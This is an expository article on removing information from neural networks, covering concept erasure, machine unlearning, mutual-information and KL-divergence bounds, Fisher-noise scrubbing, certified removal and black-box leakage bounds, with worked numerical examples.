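# Removing information from neural network activations: guarantees, residual leakage and limits

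## What is removed, and who might still read it

Removing information from a neural network means changing the network, or the numbers it computes, so that someone who inspects it can no longer learn a chosen fact. One reason to do this is that European data-protection law lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data, sometimes after a company has trained a model on it. Another is that a firm that screens job applications may want its software to work without any information about the applicant's gender. Some removal methods change the network's weights, which stay fixed after training. Others change its activations, the numbers it computes for each input. The two kinds of method differ in what they protect and from whom.

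### One input through a small network

Suppose a toy network screens job applicants using two numbers, their years of experience and years of career break. One applicant has 2 years of experience and a 1-year break. The first layer has two units. One subtracts the break from the experience and gets 1, and the other adds them and gets 3. Each unit also replaces a negative result with zero, which changes nothing here. The last layer uses only the first unit. It gives "interview" a score of 1 and "reject" a score of 0, and a standard formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 73% and 27%.

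The multipliers in these sums are the weights, which stay the same for every applicant. The pair (1, 3) is the activation of the first layer for this applicant. The scores and the probabilities are the final activations, and a customer who uses the network over the internet may see them.

A customer who sees only the output, 73%, can work out that the difference between experience and break is 1, but not what either number is. The applicant might have 2 and 1, or 10 and 9. Someone who sees the hidden layer's values, (1, 3), can solve for both original numbers, including the career break.

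A large language model has the same parts but more numbers. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a long vector of numbers for every token. Below, X is an activation before editing and Z is the same activation after editing.

### A training example, or an attribute of the input

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) introduces the first kind of removal with an imagined request to remove images of the digit 6 from every classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the example, a crude remedy has already been tried for the digit 9. Its score was removed from the output, so the classifiers return nine scores instead of ten, but their weights may still carry what they learned from images of the 9.

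The images to be removed are the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The natural standard of success is a retrained reference, a network trained from scratch without the forget set. A standard like this is necessary because some facts about unseen data can always be guessed. For example, if the training set consists of faces, the forgotten faces probably had two eyes. Removal fails only if the network reveals more than such guesses. Scrubbing, as Golatkar and colleagues define it, changes the trained weights until no function of the weights can distinguish them from those of a network trained without the forget set.

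Concept erasure instead targets an attribute C of the input that the network is currently processing. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) gives the example of résumé screening. The network turns a new résumé into an activation X, which reflects the candidate's gender along with much else. An erasure function then computes Z from X, without taking the gender as input, and passes Z on. Z should carry no information about gender but keep as much of the other information in X as possible. The amount it keeps is its utility. Replacing every X with the same constant would erase gender perfectly, but it would also erase all the information needed for screening.

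Removing a training example's influence and removing a concept from the activations are not substitutes for each other. A network retrained without one woman's résumé will still pick up gender from new résumés. Erasing gender from every activation doesn't change the weights, so any information they hold about particular training résumés remains.

### Three levels of access

With black-box access, a person can send inputs and see outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, treats this as the weakest form of access to a trained model and counts access to log-probabilities as a separate type. The distinction matters for leakage because, in the toy network above, the verdict "interview" alone would reveal less than the 73% figure.

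A person with white-box access has the model itself. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024) define this as access to weights, activations and gradients (how the output responds to small changes inside the network), and note that it allows stronger attacks and further training of the model. For concept erasure, it helps to treat access to activations separately, because a company can share activations and keep the weights. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues describe such a case, in which a data distributor shares representations with customers while protecting the gender or race of the people represented.

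For traces of training data, weights rank as the most revealing level of access, because whoever has them can compute activations and outputs for any input they choose. Golatkar and colleagues design for the white-box attacker for this reason, and because nobody knew how much a patient attacker could recover from outputs alone. The ranking doesn't hold for an attribute of somebody else's input, because the weights alone don't reveal that input. An attacker with the weights of a résumé screener still needs to see the activation that a particular résumé produced, which the weights then help to interpret.

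### Measuring information with a coin

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable C whose values have probabilities p, it is

H(C) = Σ p log₂(1/p),

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, explain the unit with the game of twenty questions: the smallest average number of yes-or-no questions that pins down C lies between H(C) and H(C) + 1. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For a yes-or-no variable the entropy depends on a single probability p, and the usual notation is h(p).

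Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about C that comes from seeing Z:

I(C;Z) = H(C) − H(C|Z),

where H(C|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a friend reports the result, wrongly one time in ten. Before the report the uncertainty is 1 bit. After it, h(0.1) = 0.47 bits remain, so the report carries 0.53 bits about the coin. If the friend is wrong half the time, the report carries nothing. Mutual information is zero only when the two variables are independent, and for that reason "I(C;Z) = 0" is the strictest definition of erasure.

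The Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence compares two probability distributions, P and Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q).

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is zero only if P and Q are identical, and it is asymmetric. Let P be a fair coin and Q a two-headed one. Polyanskiy and Wu point out that after seven heads in a row you will suspect the coin is two-headed but cannot be certain, while a single tail proves that it is fair. So D(Q‖P) is 1 bit and D(P‖Q) is infinite. Mutual information is the KL divergence from the true joint distribution of C and Z to the one they would have if they were independent. For the unreliable friend, the four combinations of toss and report have probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. Independence would make each 0.25, and the divergence is again 0.53 bits.

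All of these quantities are defined for random variables. For a concept, the randomness comes from the inputs, because C and Z vary from one input to the next. A trained network, however, has one set of weights, and Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge that this has caused confusion. Their formal definitions use the distribution of weights that training could have produced with different random starting points and data orders. Their bounds therefore apply to the procedure, and a single scrubbed network is one sample of what that procedure can produce.

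### What later layers can recover

Suppose that Z depends on C only through X, as when an eraser sees the activation and nothing else. Then

I(C;Z) ≤ I(C;X).

The data-processing inequality can be proved by writing the information that X and Z together contain about C in two ways. This total equals the information in X alone, because Z adds nothing once X is known. It also equals the information in Z plus whatever X adds, which cannot be negative. So Z contains no more information about C than X does.

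The same argument applies to everything computed from Z afterwards, including later layers, the output and any classifier an attacker builds. If Z carries no information about C, no computation on Z alone can recover any. A guarantee in terms of mutual information is attractive because it covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The protection applies only to later layers. A hidden layer can reveal everything about C even when the output reveals nothing, as the toy network's second unit showed. The protection also depends on Z being the only route from X to the later layers. Many networks have skip connections, which copy an earlier activation past one or more layers and add it back in later. If a skip connection carries X around the eraser, the later layer depends on X directly and the inequality no longer applies to Z alone. Polyanskiy and Wu measure the flow along such a bypass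 by the information that X and the later variable share once Z is known. An eraser must sit where all the routes meet, or each route needs its own.

Other tokens can also reveal the removed information. Let C be a fair coin toss, let N be a second, independent toss, and let M record whether the two agree. Neither N nor M alone carries any information about C, but together they determine it. A language model that combines the vectors of several tokens can make this kind of comparison, so erasing C from each token's vector separately, even perfectly, does not guarantee that it is absent from the whole sequence.

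### From bits to correct guesses

A figure such as "0.1 bit of leakage" means little until one knows how often an attacker could guess right. Fano's inequality makes the conversion. For a yes-or-no attribute it reads

h(error) ≥ H(C) − I(C;Z),

where "error" is the probability that the attacker's guess is wrong. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give the intuition. To resolve what is still uncertain about C once the guess is known, first ask whether the guess was right, which costs h(error). With only two possible answers, that question settles everything.

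For a balanced attribute H(C) is 1 bit, and the limits are as follows.

| Leakage about C (bits) | Lowest possible error | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| 0.01 | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| 0.1 | 31.6% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 | 11.0% | 89.0% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

The limits are tight. A friend who misreports the coin 31.6% of the time leaks 0.1 bit and lets you guess right 68.4% of the time. For small leaks, the attacker's advantage over a coin toss grows with the square root of the leakage, so a hundredfold cut in leaked bits reduces the advantage only about tenfold, and a leak of very few bits may still matter in practice.

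Textbooks usually give a looser form of the inequality, meant for problems with many possible answers. Scarlett and Cevher warn that this form is meaningless when there are only two. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, state a version of it for a yes-or-no label. Their lower bound on the error is therefore never above zero, though their experiments do not depend on it.

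The accuracy in the table is an average over all candidates, so it can hide large differences between them. An eraser that left the gender fully readable on one résumé in ten and removed it completely from the other nine would also leak 0.1 bit on average. The attacker's overall accuracy would be only 55%, but the attacker would know the gender of a tenth of the candidates for certain. A guarantee for each individual therefore requires a stronger condition than a small average leak.

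### Why a failed probe proves little

Using Fano's inequality requires an upper limit on the mutual information, which is hard to obtain. Researchers usually test an activation with a probe, a classifier trained to predict C from Z. Unlearning is any procedure meant to remove the influence of chosen training data, called the forget set. Goel and colleagues trained linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, on each layer of a Llama language model after unlearning. The probes could still identify texts from the forget set even where tests of the model's output suggested that unlearning had worked.

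A successful probe proves that information is present, but a failed probe does not prove that it is absent, because any one predictor gives only a lower limit on the amount of information. Polyanskiy and Wu prove the general result that if the probability a predictor assigns to the true value of C is divided by that value's prior probability, the average logarithm of the ratio never exceeds I(C;Z). In the example of the friend who is wrong one time in ten, a predictor that gives each report a 90% chance of being right scores the full 0.53 bits. With the same reports, a predictor that gives each one a 60% chance scores 0.20 bits, and one that ignores them scores zero.

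A probe can also fail to detect C because of its type. Suppose an activation consists of two random bits and C is 1 when they differ. The activation determines C, but the best logistic regression, the standard linear probe, always gives C = 1 a probability of 50%, because the average activation is the same for both values of C. A small network with one hidden layer could predict C without error.

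Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this dependence on the reader into a definition. Choose a class V of predictors. Let H_V(C|Z) be the lowest average log loss (the logarithm of one over the probability given to the true answer) that any member of V achieves when it sees Z, and let H_V(C) be the lowest it achieves without Z. The usable information is the difference:

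I_V(Z→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|Z).

The class V must allow predictors to ignore their input, so that access to Z can never make prediction worse. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. In the two-bit example, usable information is zero for logistic regression and 1 bit for the small network. Xu and colleagues illustrate the gap between mutual and usable information with intercepted encrypted messages, which in principle determine the enemy's plans but are almost useless to a reader without the key. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about learned representations, which can hold a lot of information but little that is usable if the encoding is highly nonlinear.

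Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information. Mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors, and one popular method's estimates can never exceed the logarithm of the batch size. For a class V of limited complexity, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of estimating usable information from N samples, which typically shrinks like 1/√N. But the constants in the bound are large. If no predictor's log-probabilities exceed 3 nats in magnitude, then with 10,000 samples and 90% confidence, one of the two error terms alone is about 0.15 nats. Reducing that term to 0.01 nats takes more than two million samples.

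Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing can increase it. Deciphering a message, for example, makes its content usable. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the computation creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. For erasure, this means that even if linear classifiers can extract nothing about C from Z, the network's next, nonlinear layers may still transform Z into a representation from which linear classifiers can extract information about C. A guarantee against a restricted class of readers therefore holds at the layer where it was proved and need not hold at the next one.

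### The three parts of a guarantee

Any claim of removal has to specify a target, an attacker and assumptions about the data. The target may be an attribute of the current input or the influence of a forget set, and a proof about one does not apply to the other.

Each guarantee assumes an attacker with a certain level of access and a certain set of methods. Linear guardedness, for instance, means that no linear classifier predicts C from Z better than a constant guess does. It assumes an attacker who sees the activations and uses only linear methods. The condition I(C;Z) = 0 allows any method, but it still assumes that the attacker sees only Z and nothing else that bears on C.

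The assumptions about data are the easiest to overlook. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the set of possible activations is finite and that no activation ever occurs in two groups. They defend the first assumption with the example of word embeddings, since English has a finite number of words. The second implies that the unedited activation always determines a person's gender, which will not be true of every résumé. Methods that learn their edit from a sample also assume that future inputs will resemble the sample, so an eraser fitted to engineers' résumés is not guaranteed to work on nurses' résumés.

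## Scrubbing training data from a network's weights

An attacker who has the weights and knows the training procedure could run any computation on them. Golatkar and colleagues therefore compare the scrubbed weights as a whole with those of the retrained reference, and measure the difference in nats.

### A limit on what any attacker can learn

Let P denote the distribution of weights over random starting points and data orders, D the full training data, D_r the retain set, w the trained weights and S(w) the weights after scrubbing. Scrubbing is perfect if

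KL(P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r)) = 0,

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and S₀ is some change to the retrained network that makes no use of the forget set. Including S₀ makes it possible to add the same noise to both networks. If S₀ could use the forget set, the definition would be empty: one could leave w untouched, let S₀ train again on all the data, and reach a divergence of zero without removing anything.

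In practice the divergence is above zero, and its size limits the leakage. Let Y be any fact about the forget set, such as whether it contains a certain photograph, and let f be any computation on the scrubbed weights. Then

I(Y; f(S(w))) ≤ E[KL(P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r))],

where the average runs over possible forget sets. By the data-processing inequality, the result of f carries no more information about Y than the scrubbed weights carry about the forget set. That information equals the average divergence between the weights' distribution for one forget set and the mixture over all forget sets. Putting any other fixed distribution in place of the mixture can only raise the average, and the retrained distribution is fixed because the retain set is.

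Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the definition and ruin the network. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimise a sum that they call the forgetting Lagrangian:

ℒ = E[L_r(S(w))] + λ KL(P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r)).

L_r is the loss on the retain set, which measures how badly the network fits that set. λ sets how much extra loss is acceptable for each nat of information removed.

### Pairing networks by random seed

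Measuring the distribution of a deep network's weights directly is infeasible because it would take an enormous number of training runs. However, a random seed fixes the starting weights and the data order, so training with a given seed always gives the same result. The local forgetting bound uses this to pair each network with the retrained network that has the same seed. The divergence between the two overall distributions is at most the average divergence within the pairs, because mixing over seeds cannot increase the divergence.

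Adding Gaussian noise makes the divergence within a pair easy to compute. Take a single weight, with noise of standard deviation σ around a in the scrubbed network and around b in the retrained one. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at a point x is

[(x − b)² − (x − a)²] / 2σ².

For x drawn from the first distribution, (x − a)² averages σ² and (x − b)² averages σ² + (a − b)². The divergence is therefore (a − b)²/2σ² nats. For a whole network it is

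½ (h(w) − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(w) − w′),

where h(w) is the scrubbed network before noise, w′ the retrained network with the same seed and Σ the covariance of the noise. One can lower it by moving h(w) closer to w′, or by adding more noise in the directions in which they differ.

This bound adds up over weights. If a million weights are each off by one standard deviation of the noise, the total is 500,000 nats. The bound can also greatly overstate the leakage. Suppose a weight varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10, leaving out the forget set shifts it by 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Within each same-seed pair, the divergence is 50 nats. But an attacker who doesn't know the seed must distinguish two wide, almost identical distributions, whose divergence is about 0.005 nats.

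### The Newton step

For some models, a formula for h(w) gives exactly the retrained weights. For example, a model might have a single weight, which is its prediction, and be trained to minimize half the sum of squared errors. Trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10, its weight is their average, 4. To forget the 10, we use the slope and curvature of the loss on the other three numbers. At 4, the slope is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 and the curvature is 3. Subtracting the slope divided by the curvature from the weight gives 4 − 6/3 = 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3.

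The general form is the Newton step,

h(w) = w − B⁻¹∇L_r(w),

where ∇L_r is the slope of the retained loss in every direction and the matrix B, the Hessian, holds its curvature. If the loss is quadratic, the slope at w is B times the distance to the minimum, so a single step lands on the minimum. The step does not even require the retained data. At the end of training the slope of the full loss is zero, so the retained slope is the forget set's slope with the sign reversed (here −(4 − 10) = 6), and the retained curvature is the stored total minus the forget set's share (4 − 1 = 3).

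Training often stops before it reaches the minimum. Golatkar and colleagues also give a formula for this case, assuming a quadratic loss and infinitely small training steps. In effect it runs training backwards to the starting weights and then forwards again on the retain set:

h(w) = w + e^(−Bt) e^(At) d + e^(−Bt) (d_r − d) − d_r.

Here t is the training time, A is the curvature of the full loss, and d and d_r are the displacements of w from the minima of the full and the retained loss. (The paper's proposition prints d − d_r in the third term, but its proof gives d_r − d.) They tested the method, with some added noise, on logistic regression, whose loss is not quadratic. The task was to forget one of two clusters of points within a class. Over 100 training runs, the scrubbed and retrained weights overlapped almost perfectly, with less than 1 nat of information left. Training had stopped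 early, and the result depended on using the formula with t.

### Why deep networks get only noise

For a million weights, B has a trillion entries. Its inverse is also unreliable, because dividing by a curvature close to zero produces a huge step, and a negative curvature sends the step the wrong way. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) tested two common repairs, a pseudo-inverse and damping, on a small convolutional network that sorts clothing images into ten classes. After either repair, the network classified 9% to 10% of the retained images correctly, which is chance level, compared with 87% for a retrained network.

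Golatkar and colleagues replace B with the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight and never has negative curvature. They keep only its diagonal, one number per weight. The diagonal proved too crude for a Newton step but good enough for shaping noise, so for deep networks they drop the step by setting h(w) = w and only add noise.

The shape of the noise comes from the Lagrangian. In a direction with curvature b, noise of variance s raises the retained loss by bs/2. If the squared gap between the scrubbed and retrained weights averages g² in that direction, the divergence is g²/2s. The sum bs/2 + λg²/2s is smallest at

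s = √(λg²/b).

A direction that is 100 times as steep therefore gets a tenth of the variance. The noise goes mainly to weights that matter little for the retained data. In the experiments, the method worked better when the noise depended more strongly on F than this formula implies, so the final recipe departs from the derived optimum. A second version, variational forgetting, finds the noise by numerical optimisation.

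Without a step that moves the original network's weights toward those of the retrained network, the noise has to cover the whole gap between the two. To keep this gap small, Golatkar and colleagues first pretrain both networks on separate data, so that they start from the same weights and have little time to diverge. The bound then doesn't protect anyone whose images are in the pretraining data.

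### The experiments

The main tests used a small convolutional network and two image datasets. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of objects and animals, and Lacuna-10 has the faces of ten celebrities. The forget set was either 100 images from one class or the whole class. The tests compared the noise methods with four others. Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set only. The negative-gradient method trains on all the data but increases the loss on the forget set. The random-labels method trains on all the data with scrambled labels for the forget set. Hiding removes the class from the output.

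| Method | Forget-set error, 100 Lacuna images | Forget-set error, 100 CIFAR images | Forget-set error, whole CIFAR class | Test error after removing 100 CIFAR images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14.4% |
| Retraining | 15.3% | 19.3% | 100% | 14.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 13.5% |
| Negative gradient | 0% | 0% | 100% | 13.4% |
| Random labels | 6.0% | 0% | 88.1% | 13.8% |
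| Hiding | 100% | 100% | 100% | 21.0% |
| Fisher noise | 8.0% | 23.3% | 100% | 19.8% |
| Variational noise | 8.0% | 6.3% | 100% | 20.9% |

A scrubbed network should match the results in the row for retraining. A retrained network still recognises most of the 100 forgotten faces because it has seen other photographs of the same person, so a scrubbed network should get neither 0% nor 100% of them wrong. Fisher noise comes closest to retraining on the 100 CIFAR images, but it raises the test error by about five percentage points and the network misclassifies 8% of the retained images, all of which a retrained network classifies correctly.

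When a whole class must be forgotten, several methods reach 100% error on that class, so error can't distinguish them. Golatkar and colleagues therefore also measured relearning time, the number of passes through the full training data before the scrubbed network's loss falls below a set threshold. Networks scrubbed by the rival methods all relearned quickly, which suggests that the information was still in their weights. Networks scrubbed with noise took longer, closer to a network never trained on the class. Some of that delay may come from general damage, since the noise also hurts performance on the retained data.

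### The Streisand effect

A removal method can make the forgotten data easier to spot, which Golatkar and colleagues call the Streisand effect. The name comes from the singer Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit to suppress an aerial photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

They looked at how confident each network was about each image. The original network is as confident about the forget set as about the rest of its training data, so those images do not stand out. A retrained network is somewhat less confident about them. After training with random labels, the network's outputs on the forgotten images are close to an even spread over all the classes, which is unusual even for images a network has never seen. Someone with a set of candidate photographs could run them through the network and pick out the ones with unusually even outputs. Hiding the class has a similar flaw when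 only 100 of its images should be forgotten, because a network that fails on every picture of one person is conspicuous.

### What thousands of nats still allow

Golatkar and colleagues also computed the local forgetting bound for the noise methods. With Fisher noise, the bound was about 3,300 nats for 100 Lacuna images, 33,400 for 100 CIFAR images and 458,000 for a whole CIFAR class.

A yes-or-no fact holds at most 0.69 nats, so a bound above that level cannot guarantee that any single yes-or-no fact has been removed. The Lacuna bound is almost 5,000 times as large, which is 48 bits for each of the 100 images. One bit is enough to tell whether an image was in the training data, and the other 47 could identify it among more than a hundred trillion candidates. The bound for the CIFAR class is about 130 bits for each of its 5,000 images. Both bounds rule out wholesale copying. An uncompressed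 image of this size takes about 24,600 bits, five times the bound for all 100 Lacuna images together.

The true leakage may be far smaller, because pairing by seed can greatly overstate it. But an attacker who has the seed and the retained data can retrain the network and make the comparison directly. If the noise has the same shape in both networks, 3,300 nats means their centres are about 81 standard deviations apart, and the attacker could tell the networks apart with near certainty.

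The bound is also awkward to use. It holds for an average over seeds, but the reported calculation uses a single seed. Computing the bound requires the retrained network, and a company that had that network could release it instead of the scrubbed one.

### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, start from a stricter standard. Let M be the removal procedure, A the training algorithm and x the record to remove. M gives ε-certified removal if, for every set T of possible models,

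e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D without x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε.

In the looser (ε, δ) version, each probability may exceed e^ε times the other by a small amount δ. An attacker who starts from even odds can tell a model with the record removed from a retrained one at most 73% of the time with ε = 1, and at most 52.5% with ε = 0.1. Because the condition applies to every outcome, it also rules out rare cases where the attacker learns everything. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so ε = 1 keeps the divergence to at most 1 nat.

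The definition comes from differential privacy, which places the same limit on the ratio between A(D) and A(D′) for any two datasets that differ in one record. A differentially private model needs no removal step, because no single record had much influence on it. But differential privacy reduces accuracy, and Guo and colleagues point out that a weaker condition is enough for removal. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training data and looks up the closest match, isn't differentially private, but deleting a record from its memory removes that record perfectly.

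Bringing the weights close to the retrained ones is not enough to meet the standard. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each record has its own feature. The feature's weight is positive if the record was in the training data and exactly zero otherwise. A removal method that leaves the weight at 0.001 therefore still reveals that the record was in the training data.

Their own method takes a Newton step and hides the remaining error with randomness. The step is exact for least-squares regression, so ε is zero without any noise. For logistic regression, the loss still has a small gradient after the step, and its direction may reveal the deleted record. They therefore add a random linear term to the loss during training. The weights after removal are then the exact minimum for a slightly different random term, which was almost as likely to be drawn, so an attacker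 cannot tell which term was used. The error adds up across removals, and the model has to be retrained once the total reaches a fixed limit. In a scene-classification task, lowering the accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% allowed more than 10,000 removals, each requiring less than 1/250 of the computation of retraining.

This method works for linear models with a convex loss, where any local minimum is also a global minimum. Guo and colleagues extend it to deep networks only by removing data from a linear last layer. The layers below must be trained on public data or with differential privacy.

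### Certificates for neural networks in 2025 and 2026

Several later methods don't require convexity, including approximate Newton steps and noisy gradient descent (*SoK*, a 2026 survey). *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee that makes no assumptions about the loss. Most earlier methods of this kind need a smooth loss, and often a known limit on how fast its slope changes, which is hard to obtain for a real network.

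Their method, noisy fine-tuning, first shrinks the weights to a maximum length C₀. It then trains on the retain set, limiting each gradient to a length C₁ and adding Gaussian noise at every step. Now imagine the same procedure starting from a retrained network. The two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart, the limit on the gradients keeps the paths from separating quickly, and the noise gradually hides which path is which. With learning rate γ and T steps, a noise variance of

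σ² = 9 log(1/δ) (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

is enough for (ε, δ)-unlearning, if ε is below 3 log(1/δ). Ordinary training on the retain set can follow, because it never touches the forget set. The standard of comparison is a retrained network that has gone through the same noisy steps, so the certificate doesn't promise that the result is any good.

Koloskova and colleagues removed a tenth of the training data from a CIFAR-10 network with 20,000 weights, using ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. In the run they show, the noise eliminated nearly all of the network's accuracy, but further training restored it. The network took 23 passes through the data to get back to 50% accuracy, compared with 30 for retraining. They also trained a three-layer head on a frozen, publicly pretrained network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the head reached 60% accuracy after 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. A differentially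 private version never exceeded 20% accuracy, even with ε = 50.

The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights, so the noise damages larger networks more. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied noisy fine-tuning to a small vision transformer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 further steps.

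They also argue that this kind of certificate defeats its own purpose because it holds for any starting weights, including random ones. If the procedure reliably produces a good network from the trained weights in a few steps, it must do nearly as well from random weights, which makes it a fast way to retrain. By this reasoning, the savings that Koloskova and colleagues report may depend little on knowledge kept from the original network.

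Dolgova and Stich instead add noise to one block of weight directions at a time and replace the worst-case distance C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained networks. The estimate comes from ten pairs of training runs with shared seeds, similar to the pairs in the local forgetting bound. When they removed one CIFAR-10 class, the method reached 83.4% test accuracy in under a minute, compared with 86.1% in 46 minutes for retraining. The certificate now depends on the estimate, so it may not hold if a particular deletion moves the weights further than estimated.

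Another way to reduce the noise is to calibrate it to the retained data, which stay the same. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) illustrate this with a median in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*. Suppose someone publishes the median of a list of salaries between zero and a million. Differential privacy requires enough noise for the worst possible list, in which one record could shift the median by hundreds of thousands. For unlearning, the noise only has to cover the gaps between the retained salaries near the middle. Their examples are classical problems such as this one and regression with a convex loss, and they leave open how to compute the smaller noise level efficiently.

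In *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025) study the basic step of the negative-gradient method, a single update that raises the loss on one training example. They prove that this step meets their criterion for removal in two-layer networks when the training examples are nearly orthogonal. The criterion requires the new weights to approximately satisfy conditions that any retrained network would also satisfy. Meeting it is necessary for successful removal, but the criterion is weaker than (ε, δ) indistinguishability.

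Deletion requests arrive one after another, and an attacker can compare successive releases of a model. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* that one Newton step per deletion is enough to certify each release separately, provided the developer keeps an unpublished, noise-free copy of the weights. Certifying the whole sequence takes two steps per deletion, or three if the developer keeps only the published versions. These results cover regularised generalised linear models, such as regularised logistic regression.

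All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, show that after many deletions a model can solve the stored, rounded equations perfectly and still be too far from the retrained model. Their software checks the actual numbers before release. Its largest test used a linear head on frozen features from a three-billion-parameter network, and the check covers only the head. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes exact unlearning as computationally infeasible for large language models as a whole.

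## Bounding what queries to a scrubbed network reveal

Companies that offer a network over the internet usually keep its weights private, so an attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto had already bounded what scrubbed weights reveal, and in *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020) they extended the bound to what such an attacker can learn. They also improved their 2019 scrubbing method for deep networks, which only added noise, by first moving the weights towards those of the retrained reference.

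### From the forget set to the outputs

Information about the forget set reaches the attacker along a chain:

forget set → trained weights → scrubbed weights → outputs for the attacker's queries

Each item depends on the forget set only through the item before it, so the data-processing inequality applies. Write D_f for the forget set, Y for any fact about it, S(w) for the scrubbed weights and f(x) for the scrubbed network's final activations on a list of queries x. Then

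I(Y; f(x)) ≤ I(D_f; f(x)) ≤ I(D_f; S(w)).

The middle term is the black-box leakage and the right-hand term is the white-box leakage. The second inequality holds because anyone with the weights can compute the outputs.

Both leakages are hard to compute directly, so Golatkar and colleagues again compare the scrubbed network with a retrained one. The black-box leakage is at most the average KL divergence between the outputs of the two networks. As with the weights, pairing networks that share a random seed makes this bound possible to calculate.

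### The two Gaussian bounds

Both bounds come from the KL divergence between two Gaussian distributions. For a single weight with equal noise in both networks, it is (a − b)²/2σ², where a and b are the scrubbed and retrained weights before noise. If the noise has variance s in the scrubbed network and s₀ in the retrained one, the two distributions also differ in width, and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of their densities gives

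½ [(a − b)²/s₀ + s/s₀ − log(s/s₀) − 1].

For a network with p weights, the same calculation gives the white-box bound:

I(D_f; S(w)) ≤ ½ E[Δwᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ Δw + tr(ΣΣ₀⁻¹) − log|ΣΣ₀⁻¹| − p].

Δw is the scrubbing error, the gap between the scrubbed and retrained weights before noise is added. Σ and Σ₀ are the covariances of the noise in the two networks, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the bars denote a determinant. If both networks get the same noise, the last three terms cancel and only the term with Δw remains.

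For the outputs, one more approximation is necessary. If the noise is small, each output changes roughly in proportion to it. Let J be the matrix of these sensitivities, with a row for each output value and a column for each weight. Noise with covariance Σ in the weights then becomes noise with covariance Σₓ = JΣJᵀ in the outputs, and the black-box bound is

I(D_f; f(x)) ≤ ½ E[Δfᵀ Σₓ₀⁻¹ Δf + tr(ΣₓΣₓ₀⁻¹) − log|ΣₓΣₓ₀⁻¹| − k].

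Here Δf is the gap between the two networks' outputs before noise, Σₓ₀ is the covariance of the retrained network's outputs, and k is the number of output values that the attacker sees. The white-box bound is exact for Gaussian noise, but the accuracy of the black-box bound depends on the approximation, which may fail when there is a lot of noise.

The paper omits the factor ½ from both formulas. Its main text also has a plus sign before the log-determinant, where the appendix correctly has a minus sign. Leaving out the ½ only makes the bounds twice as large as they need to be, but the wrong sign is more serious because it can make a bound negative. For one weight with no scrubbing error and half the reference variance, the printed formula gives −1.19 nats instead of the correct 0.10.

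### A scrubbing error that only some queries can detect

Suppose a network has two weights. Scrubbing gives the first weight the value retraining would have given it but leaves the second 3 units away, so the error is (0, 3). The scrubbed and retrained networks both get noise of variance 1 in each weight. The white-box bound is ½(0² + 3²) = 4.5 nats.

Now suppose the output is a times the first weight plus b times the second, where a and b depend on the query. The two networks' outputs differ by 3b and the noise in the output has variance a² + b², so the bound for one query is 9b²/(2(a² + b²)).

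| Sensitivity to the two weights (a, b) | Gap between the outputs | Standard deviation of the noise | Black-box bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4.5 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1.41 | 2.25 |
| (10, 1) | 3 | 10.05 | 0.04 |
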